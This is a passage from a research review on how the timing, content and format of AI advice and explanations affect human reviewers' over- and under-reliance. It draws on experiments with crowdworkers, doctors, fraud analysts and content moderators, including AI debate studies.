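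With the more accurate AI, people made significantly more correct final choices when it acted as recommender than when it acted as analyzer or devil's advocate. With the less accurate AI, they tended to do best with the analyzer, though its advantage was significant only over the devil's advocate. When the less accurate AI was wrong, people made fewer mistakes with the analyzer (p < 0.001) or the devil's advocate (p < 0.05) than with the recommender. When the more accurate AI was right, they made more mistakes with either of those two roles than with the recommender.

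The recommender already showed words against its own verdict, so the experiment mainly shows the effect of withholding the verdict, not of adding objections to it. The results for wrong verdicts from the more accurate AI are also uncertain, because that AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items. With either AI, participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate. The study took about 20 minutes, but the researchers did not measure decision time.

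Kornowicz measured time in an experiment that asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. Participants received £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. An AI gave them its own estimate, evidence on each side, or both. It would have been right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the study.

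The table gives Kornowicz's results. He scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, which was 1 if the income was above the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178.

| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
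| AI's estimate, with evidence for and against | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The scores do not differ significantly, but some of the decision times do. Adding evidence for and against to the AI's estimate made each decision take 16 seconds (39%) longer and did not improve people's estimates. This is the closest comparison here to adding a two-sided explanation to a classifier's score. It can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong verdicts, because both the AI and the people gave probabilities rather than verdicts.

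Kornowicz attributes the lack of improvement partly to superficial use of the evidence. But 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see the evidence opened both sides for all four individuals. A more basic problem is that neither side's evidence could verify what someone earned. The AI may also have been too weak to help much, since 44% of people who worked without it outscored it.

Le and colleagues had more success with a similar design, and Kornowicz notes that it didn't slow their participants down. Le's participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and they saw some of the evidence from the start. It is hard to tell which difference between the studies mattered. Kornowicz's participants scored worse on average when they had to click to see the evidence, so hiding it may have hurt their performance, but the difference could be due to chance. They also made only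 four decisions each, which gave them little time to learn how to use the evidence, whereas a fraud reviewer would probably get faster with practice.

### Two models arguing before a human judge

Larger experiments on opposing arguments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right only half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant's argument is like a long explanation supporting a classifier's verdict, while a debate is like a two-sided explanation without a verdict.

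*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both arrangements with human and language-model judges. The human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the passage and the judges could not, an advantage that a fraud classifier usually lacks.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using language models as judges. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single advocate was, because greater persuasiveness helped advocates of wrong answers more than advocates of right ones. If people respond in the same way, explanations that only support the verdict could become more dangerous as language models improve, while two-sided ones could become more useful.

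*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative results on human judges. Its 68 participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single advocate. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, wrote all the arguments. Participants answered before and after three rounds in which they could question the models.

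Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single advocate. The difference in final accuracy was significant overall (p < 0.01), but not among sceptical participants alone. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate.

Rahman and colleagues also break down the single-advocate results by whether the advocate was right and whether the participant initially agreed with it, so we can calculate H and F by treating the advocate's answer as a verdict. After participants heard the advocate, their agreement with it rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. Their d′ barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.67. The advocate mostly made them more willing to agree, as the persuasion account predicts.

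Picking the right side of a debate 70.1% of the time means picking the wrong side 29.9% of the time, which is equivalent to an H of 70%, an F of 30% and a d′ of 1.05, up from 0.67 before the debate. People who heard both sides accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who heard a single advocate (30% compared with 63%), but also fewer right ones (70% compared with 84%). The difference in d′ is about twice its standard error, without allowing for repeated judgments by the same people. This is better evidence than the science problems that opposing arguments can improve discrimination, but it is not conclusive.

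Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, far longer than a reviewer could spend on most flagged payments. Participants could also ask questions, which a fixed explanation doesn't allow, so the benefit may not come entirely from having arguments on both sides.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used written debates that judges could only read, a format closer to an explanation on a reviewer's screen. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or supported only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, and each wrote three contributions of up to 100 words. They had no sources hidden from the judge.

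Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate (p = 0.028). Among those who heard a single advocate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 judges in the group, its final accuracy of 57.6% (53 correct) is not clearly better than guessing. It is also not clearly better than the single-advocate group's 48.8%, because the difference of about 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8.

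Two more groups make the result more convincing. They read debates and answered before discussing the question with other people or with language models. Across all three groups, with about 324 judges in total, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. Discussing the question afterwards did not significantly improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues do not report how long judges took, but reading up to 600 words would take most people two or three minutes.

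In their experiments with language models as judges, debate improved the accuracy of some models and lowered that of others, so the finding by Khan and colleagues about more persuasive debaters may not apply to people.

Earlier debate experiments also had mixed results. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, debate has worked best when the debaters could see information that the judge could not. Without that advantage, judges who read a debate have not consistently done better than judges who answered directly. A fraud reviewer can open the whole account history but may not have time to read it, so their situation falls between these two. In the invented payment, an opposing argument that only reinterprets the new phone and the new payee adds nothing, but one that points to the roofing firm gives a hurried reviewer a fact they would probably have missed.

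### When rejecting more verdicts improves accuracy

People who see reasons on both sides generally accept fewer wrong verdicts than people who see reasons on one side, but they often accept fewer right verdicts too. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right, as in the thousand-payment example.

The table shows the estimated AI accuracy at which the two approaches would lead to the same number of correct decisions. Below that level, showing both sides leads to more correct decisions. The estimates in the first two rows assume that people accept right and wrong verdicts at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy. The third is a rough estimate, based on both groups being similarly accurate when the classifier judged 60% of the reviews correctly.

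| Comparison | Change in right verdicts accepted | Change in wrong verdicts accepted | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: two-sided instead of supporting explanation | −6 points | −11 points | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate instead of a single advocate | −14 points | −33 points | 70% |
| Reingold and colleagues: dissent added to supporting words | Probably lower | Lower | About 60% |

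These estimates are surprisingly close for such different tasks, though each is uncertain. The results of *Beyond Recommender* are broadly consistent with them, since withholding the recommendation reduced accuracy when the AI was right about 90% of the items, but not when it was right about 65%.

The comparison with a bare verdict is less certain, because only a few of these experiments included one. Palod and colleagues found that people did better with two-sided explanations on both right and wrong answers, which would mean there is no break-even point, but their sample was too small to establish this. Kornowicz found no benefit from adding two-sided evidence to a bare estimate, and people took longer with it.

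If a missed fraud again costs the bank four times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, the break-even point in the first row falls from 64% to about 31%. A bank whose flags are right 80% of the time would then do better with supporting reasons than with two-sided ones. A bank whose flags are right 7% of the time, as in the earlier example, would still do better with two-sided reasons. This assumes that its reviewers behave like these participants, which they may not do if they expect false alarms.

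## Experiments that delay the advice or show it only when needed

Two-sided explanations on every case take time to read, and they can lead people to reject right verdicts along with wrong ones. A bank could instead keep the classifier's output as it is and change when the reviewer sees it. If reviewers accept wrong verdicts because they see them before thinking about the case, a delay might help as much as a better explanation.

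For the £1,840 payment, the bank could try any of these arrangements:

- **Decide first:** The reviewer reads the account history and chooses "block" or "release". The classifier's verdict and reasons then appear, and the reviewer can change the decision.
- **Advice after a disagreement:** The reviewer decides first, but the verdict appears only if it differs from the reviewer's decision.
- **Advice on request:** The verdict stays hidden until the reviewer clicks a button.
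- **Forced pause:** The account history appears at once and the verdict thirty seconds later.
- **Trust-dependent reasons:** The reviewer regularly rates how far they trust the classifier. A low rating brings up reasons for the verdict, such as the new phone, and a high rating brings up reasons against it, such as the roofing firm.

The bank can delay only the score and the reasons, unless it mixes in some payments that the classifier passed, as it would for Miller's evaluative AI.

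### The same explanation, shown later

Buçinca and colleagues tested three delays on 199 crowdworkers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanation showed how much carbohydrate each suggested substitute would save and how similar the flavour would be.

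Some participants saw the advice and explanation together with the photograph. Others had to answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. Buçinca and colleagues call these delays "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for tools such as checklists that interrupt quick judgments and make people think. The explanation was the same in each case, so the experiment tests timing separately from content.

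The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

| What people saw | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right choice over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a | 42% |
| Advice at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Advice after a delay | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The delays reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). Palod and colleagues found a fall of 11 points when they replaced supporting explanations with two-sided ones, but the tasks are too different to rank the two remedies. Even after a delay, people who received wrong advice did much worse than people who received none.

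Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging by the table, they chose correctly in about 67% of those cases after a delay and 72% when the advice came at once. This gives a d′ (a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong) of roughly 0.5 with the delays and 0.2 without, so the delays seem to have helped people judge the advice as well as making them more doubtful of it. On these figures, a delay improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about four-fifths of the time.

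Results for the three delays did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first, clicking or waiting works best.

Participants found the delayed designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult to use. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues still see a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is, because participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

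They also examined who benefited, using a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the delays increased correct choices by similar amounts in both halves of the sample, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoyed effort more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The halves differed more on a stricter measure that also required the best substitute, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to 6% in the second. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the delays mainly help people who enjoy thinking, but they tested each half separately and did not test whether the effects differed between them. Only the half who enjoyed effort more trusted and liked the delayed designs significantly less.

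### Comparing faces before seeing the match

Deciding first could also make good advice harder to accept, because the reviewer then has an opinion to defend. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on delayed advice, all preregistered (the researchers published their plans in advance). Lay people in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

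In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with a model's advice beside the faces, and 40 by deciding first and seeing the advice only if the model disagreed. After a disagreement, they switched to the model's answer 43.6% of the time.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that this last arrangement reduced over-reliance. In 0.9% of all decisions, people saw wrong advice and accepted it, compared with 2.1% when the advice was beside the faces. But this count leaves out cases where no advice appeared because the person's first answer matched the model's mistake. The table includes those cases, and its figures are derived from Kokje and colleagues' breakdown. H and F are the shares of the model's right and wrong verdicts, respectively, that people's answers matched, whether or not they had seen the verdict.

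| Decision | H | F | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 25.6% | 88.3% | 1.90 |
| Final answer, with advice only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 2.03 |
| Answer with the advice beside the faces | 94.0% | 28.3% | 92.3% | 2.13 |

Counted this way, people settled on the model's wrong answer more often when its advice came late (38%) than when it came immediately (28%). Kokje and colleagues also report that people did significantly better with immediate advice on the pairs the model got wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The figures for F are also uncertain, because the model was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

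People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the model got wrong, but on only 11% of those it got right. Advice that appears only after a disagreement can't correct these shared mistakes, because the person and the model agree. The line-up in the Robert Williams case was a weak check because a witness is also more likely to err when the software has.

In another experiment, 80 people could ask for the model's verdict, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow a verdict they requested than one that appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the model's mistakes but also missed some correct advice. Overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic advice.

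In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They asked for the score more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9% of pairs) than when it was right (12.0%), which suggests they had some sense of when to doubt it. Those who asked then followed the advice less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people requested a verdict when they were unsure of their own answer, and a score when they doubted the model's. The score gave no reasons, so it did little to settle that doubt.

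### A second opinion without reasons

Reingold and colleagues' experiment did not show whether people responded to the reasons for a dissenting verdict or just to the disagreement. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second verdicts without reasons in three preregistered experiments. Crowdworkers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them.

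In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw another crowdworker's opinion on every review as well as the AI's verdict. Depending on the group, these second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three groups over-relied on the AI less and under-relied on it more than people who saw only its verdict. Accuracy did not change significantly.

People reacted to a disagreement in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. In the statistical model Lu and colleagues fitted to their data, a typical participant with no second opinion accepted 87% of right verdicts on a typical review and 79% of wrong ones. When a second opinion came from someone who usually agreed with the AI but this time disagreed, the figures fell to 67% and 55%. In both cases d′, which measures how well participants distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, is about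 0.3, so the bare disagreement made people more doubtful of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

Second opinions could still help if they contradicted the AI mostly when it was wrong, but many of these second opinions can't have met that condition. The people who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the 20 reviews disagreed with it on 14. The AI was wrong on five, so at least nine of those 14 disagreements were mistaken.

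The second experiment, with 516 participants, attributed the same opinions either to another crowdworker or to another AI. The supposed source did not significantly affect reliance. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

In the third experiment, 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Among everyone who had this option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. Lu and colleagues then compared people who had asked at least once with similar people who didn't have the option. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones, but only in the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

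Another problem is that participants spent little time reading. In the first experiment, the median participant finished the whole task in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Many must have weighed one verdict against another while barely looking at the text. A reviewer rushing through a fraud queue may do the same, but a careful reviewer could check an objection against the record.

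### Reasons that depend on the reviewer's trust

People who trust the AI completely may need a second opinion most, but they have no reason to request one. *Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, describes a system that automatically offers counter-arguments to these people and supporting reasons to people whose trust is low.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For every problem, they gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions in groups of 30, and doctors diagnosed invented patients in groups of 20. The AI was right about 71% of the time. Some lay participants instead had an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time.

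The trust ratings were closely related to what people did on the next problem. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

If the last trust rating was below 5, the system added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. If the rating was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, the AI diagnosed a seven-year-old patient with acute laryngitis. The system kept that diagnosis but added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis instead. GPT-4o wrote these texts for both right and wrong answers, so readers could not tell from their presence whether the AI was right.

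The table compares this system with an AI that gave only its answer and confidence. Each range runs from the smallest to the largest effect across the doctors and the two kinds of lay group.

| Trust rating | Text added | Fall in the targeted error | Fall in total inappropriate reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting reasons | Under-reliance: 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
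| Above 8 | Counter-arguments | Over-reliance: 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The paper's headline result is a fall of "up to 38%" in inappropriate reliance and a gain of 20% in accuracy, the largest effects in its table. The 38% fall came from showing supporting reasons when trust was low, and the 20% gain came from showing counter-arguments when trust was high. Both figures cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. "Total inappropriate reliance" is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, so it can reach 200%, and a 38% fall doesn't mean 38 fewer errors per hundred decisions.

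The effect on a whole queue would be much smaller. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the classifier on a third of cases and their trust is above 8 in half of those. Raising accuracy by 20 percentage points on that sixth of the queue would add only about three correct decisions per hundred cases.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. When the researchers averaged results by person and left out people with fewer than three relevant problems, most of the low-trust and high-trust comparisons rested on fewer than ten people. The added text may also have changed people's later trust ratings, and therefore which problems counted as low-trust or high-trust, so random assignment doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias.

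Still, some evidence supports showing reasons selectively. The doctors' accuracy fell when supporting reasons appeared on every problem. When trust was high, lay people with the overconfident AI who saw counter-arguments on every problem did worse than those who saw none. The researchers suggest that if counter-arguments always appear, people may stop reading them closely.

Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test on lay people, participants with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, with no reasons given. This also reduced errors. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. Supporting reasons therefore probably did more than cause a delay, although the system also made people wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

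Another experiment used the same trust-dependent display with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and two groups of 30 lay people. On problems where trust was low or high and the person initially disagreed with the model, accuracy was 67.8% with the added reasons and 58.4% without them.

A bank would find it harder to know how much its reviewers trust the classifier. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier problems, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five. On new data, the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. They also did poorly at identifying moments of low or high trust, with F1 scores of 0.50 or less (F1 combines the share of such moments found with the share of detections that are right, and its maximum is 1). A bank would therefore have to keep asking its reviewers to rate their trust. Participants also learned the correct answer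 after every problem, unlike fraud reviewers.

Low trust may also be deserved. If the classifier is worse than the reviewer, a persuasive case for its verdict could make the reviewer's decisions worse. The researchers acknowledge that responding to whether trust matches the AI's actual quality might be better than responding to whether trust is high or low. They also urge developers to tell users when a system is modelling their trust, since someone could use that information to manipulate them.

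### Combining separate judgments

Another approach gives the reviewer no advice. The reviewer and the classifier judge the case separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Kokje and colleagues mention a 2018 face-matching experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one facial examiner's judgments with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy.

Berger and colleagues also argue for keeping the judgments independent. For yes-or-no decisions, a simple rule is to accept the answer if the person and the AI agree, and otherwise to ask a second person who has seen neither answer. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but needs the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI.

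Averages from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled imply that people's first answers matched 73% of the AI's right answers and 44% of its wrong ones. As a rough estimate, if every decision had two options, people would have been right about 69% of the time alone and 74% after seeing the AI's advice. The AI alone was right 77% of the time. If a second person settled disagreements between the first person and the AI, about 79% of decisions would be right.

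That estimate assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent. In practice, a difficult case will often mislead both, just as people often misjudged the face pairs that the model got wrong. Even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes could cancel the advantage over the AI alone. The rule would also require a second person in about a third of cases.

### The time each design takes

Lu and colleagues measured how second opinions changed decision times. For the other designs, the table lists the waits and extra steps they add.

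| Design | Time cost |
|---|---|
| Forced pause (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds on every case before the advice appears |
| Advice only after a disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | A second decision on about 15% of face pairs |
| Second opinion on every case (Lu and colleagues) | Decisions took 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations longer when second opinions often contradicted the AI, with no significant increase when they usually agreed |
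| Second opinion on request (Lu and colleagues) | No significant increase |
| Supporting reasons at low trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | A 15-second wait before the final answer |
| Forced pause at high trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | 10 seconds after the advice appears |

Requiring reviewers to decide first may add more time than any of these waits. In the earlier example, good reasons cut the time needed to check a case from twenty minutes to one, but a reviewer who must decide first has already spent the twenty minutes when the reasons appear. A bank could limit the lost time by requiring a first decision only on some cases, such as those where the classifier's confidence is low. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using their delays only for the small share of cases in which a delay is likely to improve the decision.

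## Experiments with people who review cases for real

Working reviewers might respond to a classifier's reasons differently from the lay people in most earlier experiments, partly because they may have learned to skip anything on the screen that doesn't help them. Researchers have tested supporting reasons on fraud analysts, content moderators and people who screen competition entries.

### Fraud analysts with a risk score

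Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, worked with a large online shop whose classifier gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the rest, where the classifier is least sure. About 15% of the orders in the experiment were fraudulent.

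All three professional fraud analysts available for this work took part. They could approve an order, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 past orders with each of seven displays. They first saw the order's record alone, then the record with the score, and then both with an explanation that listed the six features that had influenced the score most. Features in red had pushed the score towards fraud, and features in green had pulled it away.

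Three of the displays used established methods of calculating each feature's influence (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME). The last two were placebos. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this queue. With 85% of the orders honest, an analyst who approved every order would have been right more often than the real analysts were with any display. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated the revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would earn if every decision were right. With their estimates of the costs, the formula for this "regret" is

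$$\text{regret} = \frac{3V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8V_{\text{blocked}}}{4V_{\text{honest}}}$$

V is the total value of the frauds that analysts missed, of the honest orders they blocked, or of all honest orders. An honest order counts for four times its value because the researchers expect the customer to spend another three times that amount in future. A customer whose order is blocked has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times its value. This is 3.75 times the cost of wrongly blocking an order of the same value, close to the four-to-one ratio in the earlier examples.

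The table gives the results, with an estimate of the analysts' own time in the last column. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague spends ten minutes on each escalated order, and their average times appear to include those minutes, so the estimate excludes them.

| Display | Frauds caught | Honest orders blocked | Accuracy | Regret | Escalated | Seconds per order | Seconds without escalation |
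|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Record and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| Score and random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
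| Score and irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score cut the average decision time by almost 30 seconds and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. Both changes were statistically significant. Regret hardly changed because the analysts caught no more frauds than before. They improved only by blocking fewer honest customers, and blocking an honest customer costs less than missing a fraud.

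About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from analysts escalating fewer orders. They did their own part of the work only about six seconds faster, and some of that may have come from practice, since they always saw the record by itself first.

Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of correctness compared with the score alone, even at a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.10. They may have done harm, as analysts caught about 39% of frauds with the three real explanations, compared with 49% with the score alone. But there were only about 75 frauds for each display, so the difference is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

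Analysts took 6 to 16 seconds longer to decide with explanations than with the score alone, and the increase was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Practice can't explain the increase, because the explanations came later in the experiment, when practice should have made the analysts faster. The experimental setting may account for part of the extra time, since at least some of the analysts checked the listed features more carefully than they might have at work.

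Analysts made about the same decisions with placebo explanations, which showed random or irrelevant features, as with real ones, so the content of the real explanations had no measurable effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the classifier picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, an explanation mostly repeats what an analyst would have noticed in the record anyway.

For the £1,840 payment, a list of this kind could show that the phone is new and that the payee was added eleven minutes earlier. It could include the roofing firm only if the classifier already used the customer's card payments, in which case the score would already reflect them. A written counter-argument could at least include a fact that the score doesn't reflect.

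### What the analysts thought of the explanations

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information on the screen. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the record alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They rated the information highly for 54% of decisions with the score and 60% to 68% with the real explanations.

With the placebos, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score. They rated the information as worse than the record alone, although the whole record was still on the screen. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this did not change how well they did the job.

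In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different habits. One used explanations to find parts of the record to look at, as long as the explanations kept making sense. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and worked much faster as a result. The third read the explanations carefully and double-checked them.

The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to check against the rest of the record, and figures on how accurate an explanation had been for earlier orders. The first request is very close to what Fok and Weld call verifiability. The analysts also pointed out that in their real work they get regular feedback, including on particular orders they misjudged. The experiment gave them none, so it can't show whether they would have learned to use the explanations better over several months.

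### Why an earlier experiment came out differently

Jesus and colleagues had already tested the same three methods with the same shop and analysts in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021). Several researchers worked on both studies. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the earlier experiment suggested that analysts were faster but much less accurate with the score than with the record alone, and that adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy but reduced the time saved. Someone who read only that study could reasonably conclude that a score is dangerous without an explanation.

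Amarasinghe and colleagues think its design was misleading. The researchers adjusted the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent, although the true share is about 15%. They measured accuracy, which gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a blocked customer and doesn't account for the value of the order. Analysts could only approve or reject orders, although in real work they pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The samples were also smaller, with 200 orders for each display without explanations and 300 for each display with them.

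The newer figures allow a partial check of this argument. Suppose half of the orders had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate orders as in the table. They would have been right about 65% of the time with the record alone, 69% with the score, and 64% or 65% with the score and a real explanation. The score would still have helped, but adding an explanation would not. The artificial mix therefore can't have produced the earlier result just by giving frauds more weight in the average. Either the analysts behaved differently or chance played a part.

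Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds may perform worse when half the orders are fraudulent. This is plausible, but that expectation should have hurt their performance with every display, not mainly when they saw the score without reasons. Because the second experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which change mattered.

The second experiment is still the better guide to a real queue, since it used more orders, a realistic share of fraud and realistic costs. Its main weakness is that it tested only three analysts. The results held when the researchers allowed for differences between the three, but other analysts might behave differently. The experiment also can't show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict, because a score such as 560 isn't a verdict.

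### Moderators with tagged posts

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of reason with more reviewers. Each of 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judged 2,400 posts from a public collection. They saw 800 posts alone, 800 with a description of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that supposedly broke it. The tags labelled each phrase's role. In a post that calls immigrants parasites, for example, one tag marks "immigrants" as the target and another marks the insult as a dehumanising comparison.

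The researchers varied the order of the displays and rotated which posts appeared in each display. A moderator normally sees a post because something has flagged it, so showing the post alone is roughly equivalent to showing a flag with no explanation.

| Added to the post | Average change in time per post | Moderators who became faster | No significant change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the rule | 0.02 seconds longer | 5 | 13 | 7 |
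| Tags on the words | 1.34 seconds shorter | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. With a standard error of 0.32 seconds, the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds. Describing the rule made no difference, which is unsurprising for people who know the rules by heart. A tag is more useful to them because it shows them the right words, which they can read to check the tag.

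Results varied widely between moderators. Without any explanation, the fastest took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest took 45.03. The three who slowed down with the tags had all seen that display first. Calabrese and colleagues think moderators needed time to get used to the posts, because these differed from the ones they usually review, and 48% of the moderators said the same in a survey. Getting used to the posts is unlikely to explain the time saved with the tags, because the tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other displays came first for eight, which put the tags at a slight disadvantage, if any.

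Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, either overall or on the posts where the explanation was wrong, which matter more here. For each display, 80 of the 800 posts broke no rule, and another 80 broke a rule but came with a faulty explanation. With 25 moderators, that is about 2,000 judgments of each kind. If every judgment were independent, a change of more than about three percentage points would have been significant. This is the best evidence so far that supporting reasons can speed up professionals without making them accept more wrong verdicts. Calabrese and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with crowdworkers, wrong explanations could change people's minds about whether a post was hateful.

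The accuracy figures measure agreement with crowdworkers' labels, which were adapted to fit the platform's rules. Moderators agreed with those labels on between 73% and 92% of posts when they saw only the post. Platforms usually treat moderators' own judgment as the standard, so some of the moderators' "errors" may have been mistakes in the labels.

Of the 25 moderators, 84% preferred the tags, 8% preferred the description of the rule and 8% had no preference. By their own account, 60% used the tags consistently, 32% looked at them when in doubt and 8% ignored them. Only 8% said they used the description consistently, while 80% looked at it when in doubt and 12% ignored it. The moderators' preference matched what helped them, unlike the fraud analysts' ratings.

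The main limitation is that no classifier produced the explanations. The best published system for tagging posts in this way had an F1 score of about 53%, and the researchers thought such frequent errors would hide any benefit from correct tags. They instead used tags from human annotators and added mistakes themselves, so that 80% of posts had a correct explanation and 90% had a correct verdict. Moderators still complained about inaccurate tags and said they sometimes had to read the whole post for context. The experiment shows how much time good tags can save, but a worse classifier might not save that time if moderators had to correct its tags or stopped looking at them.

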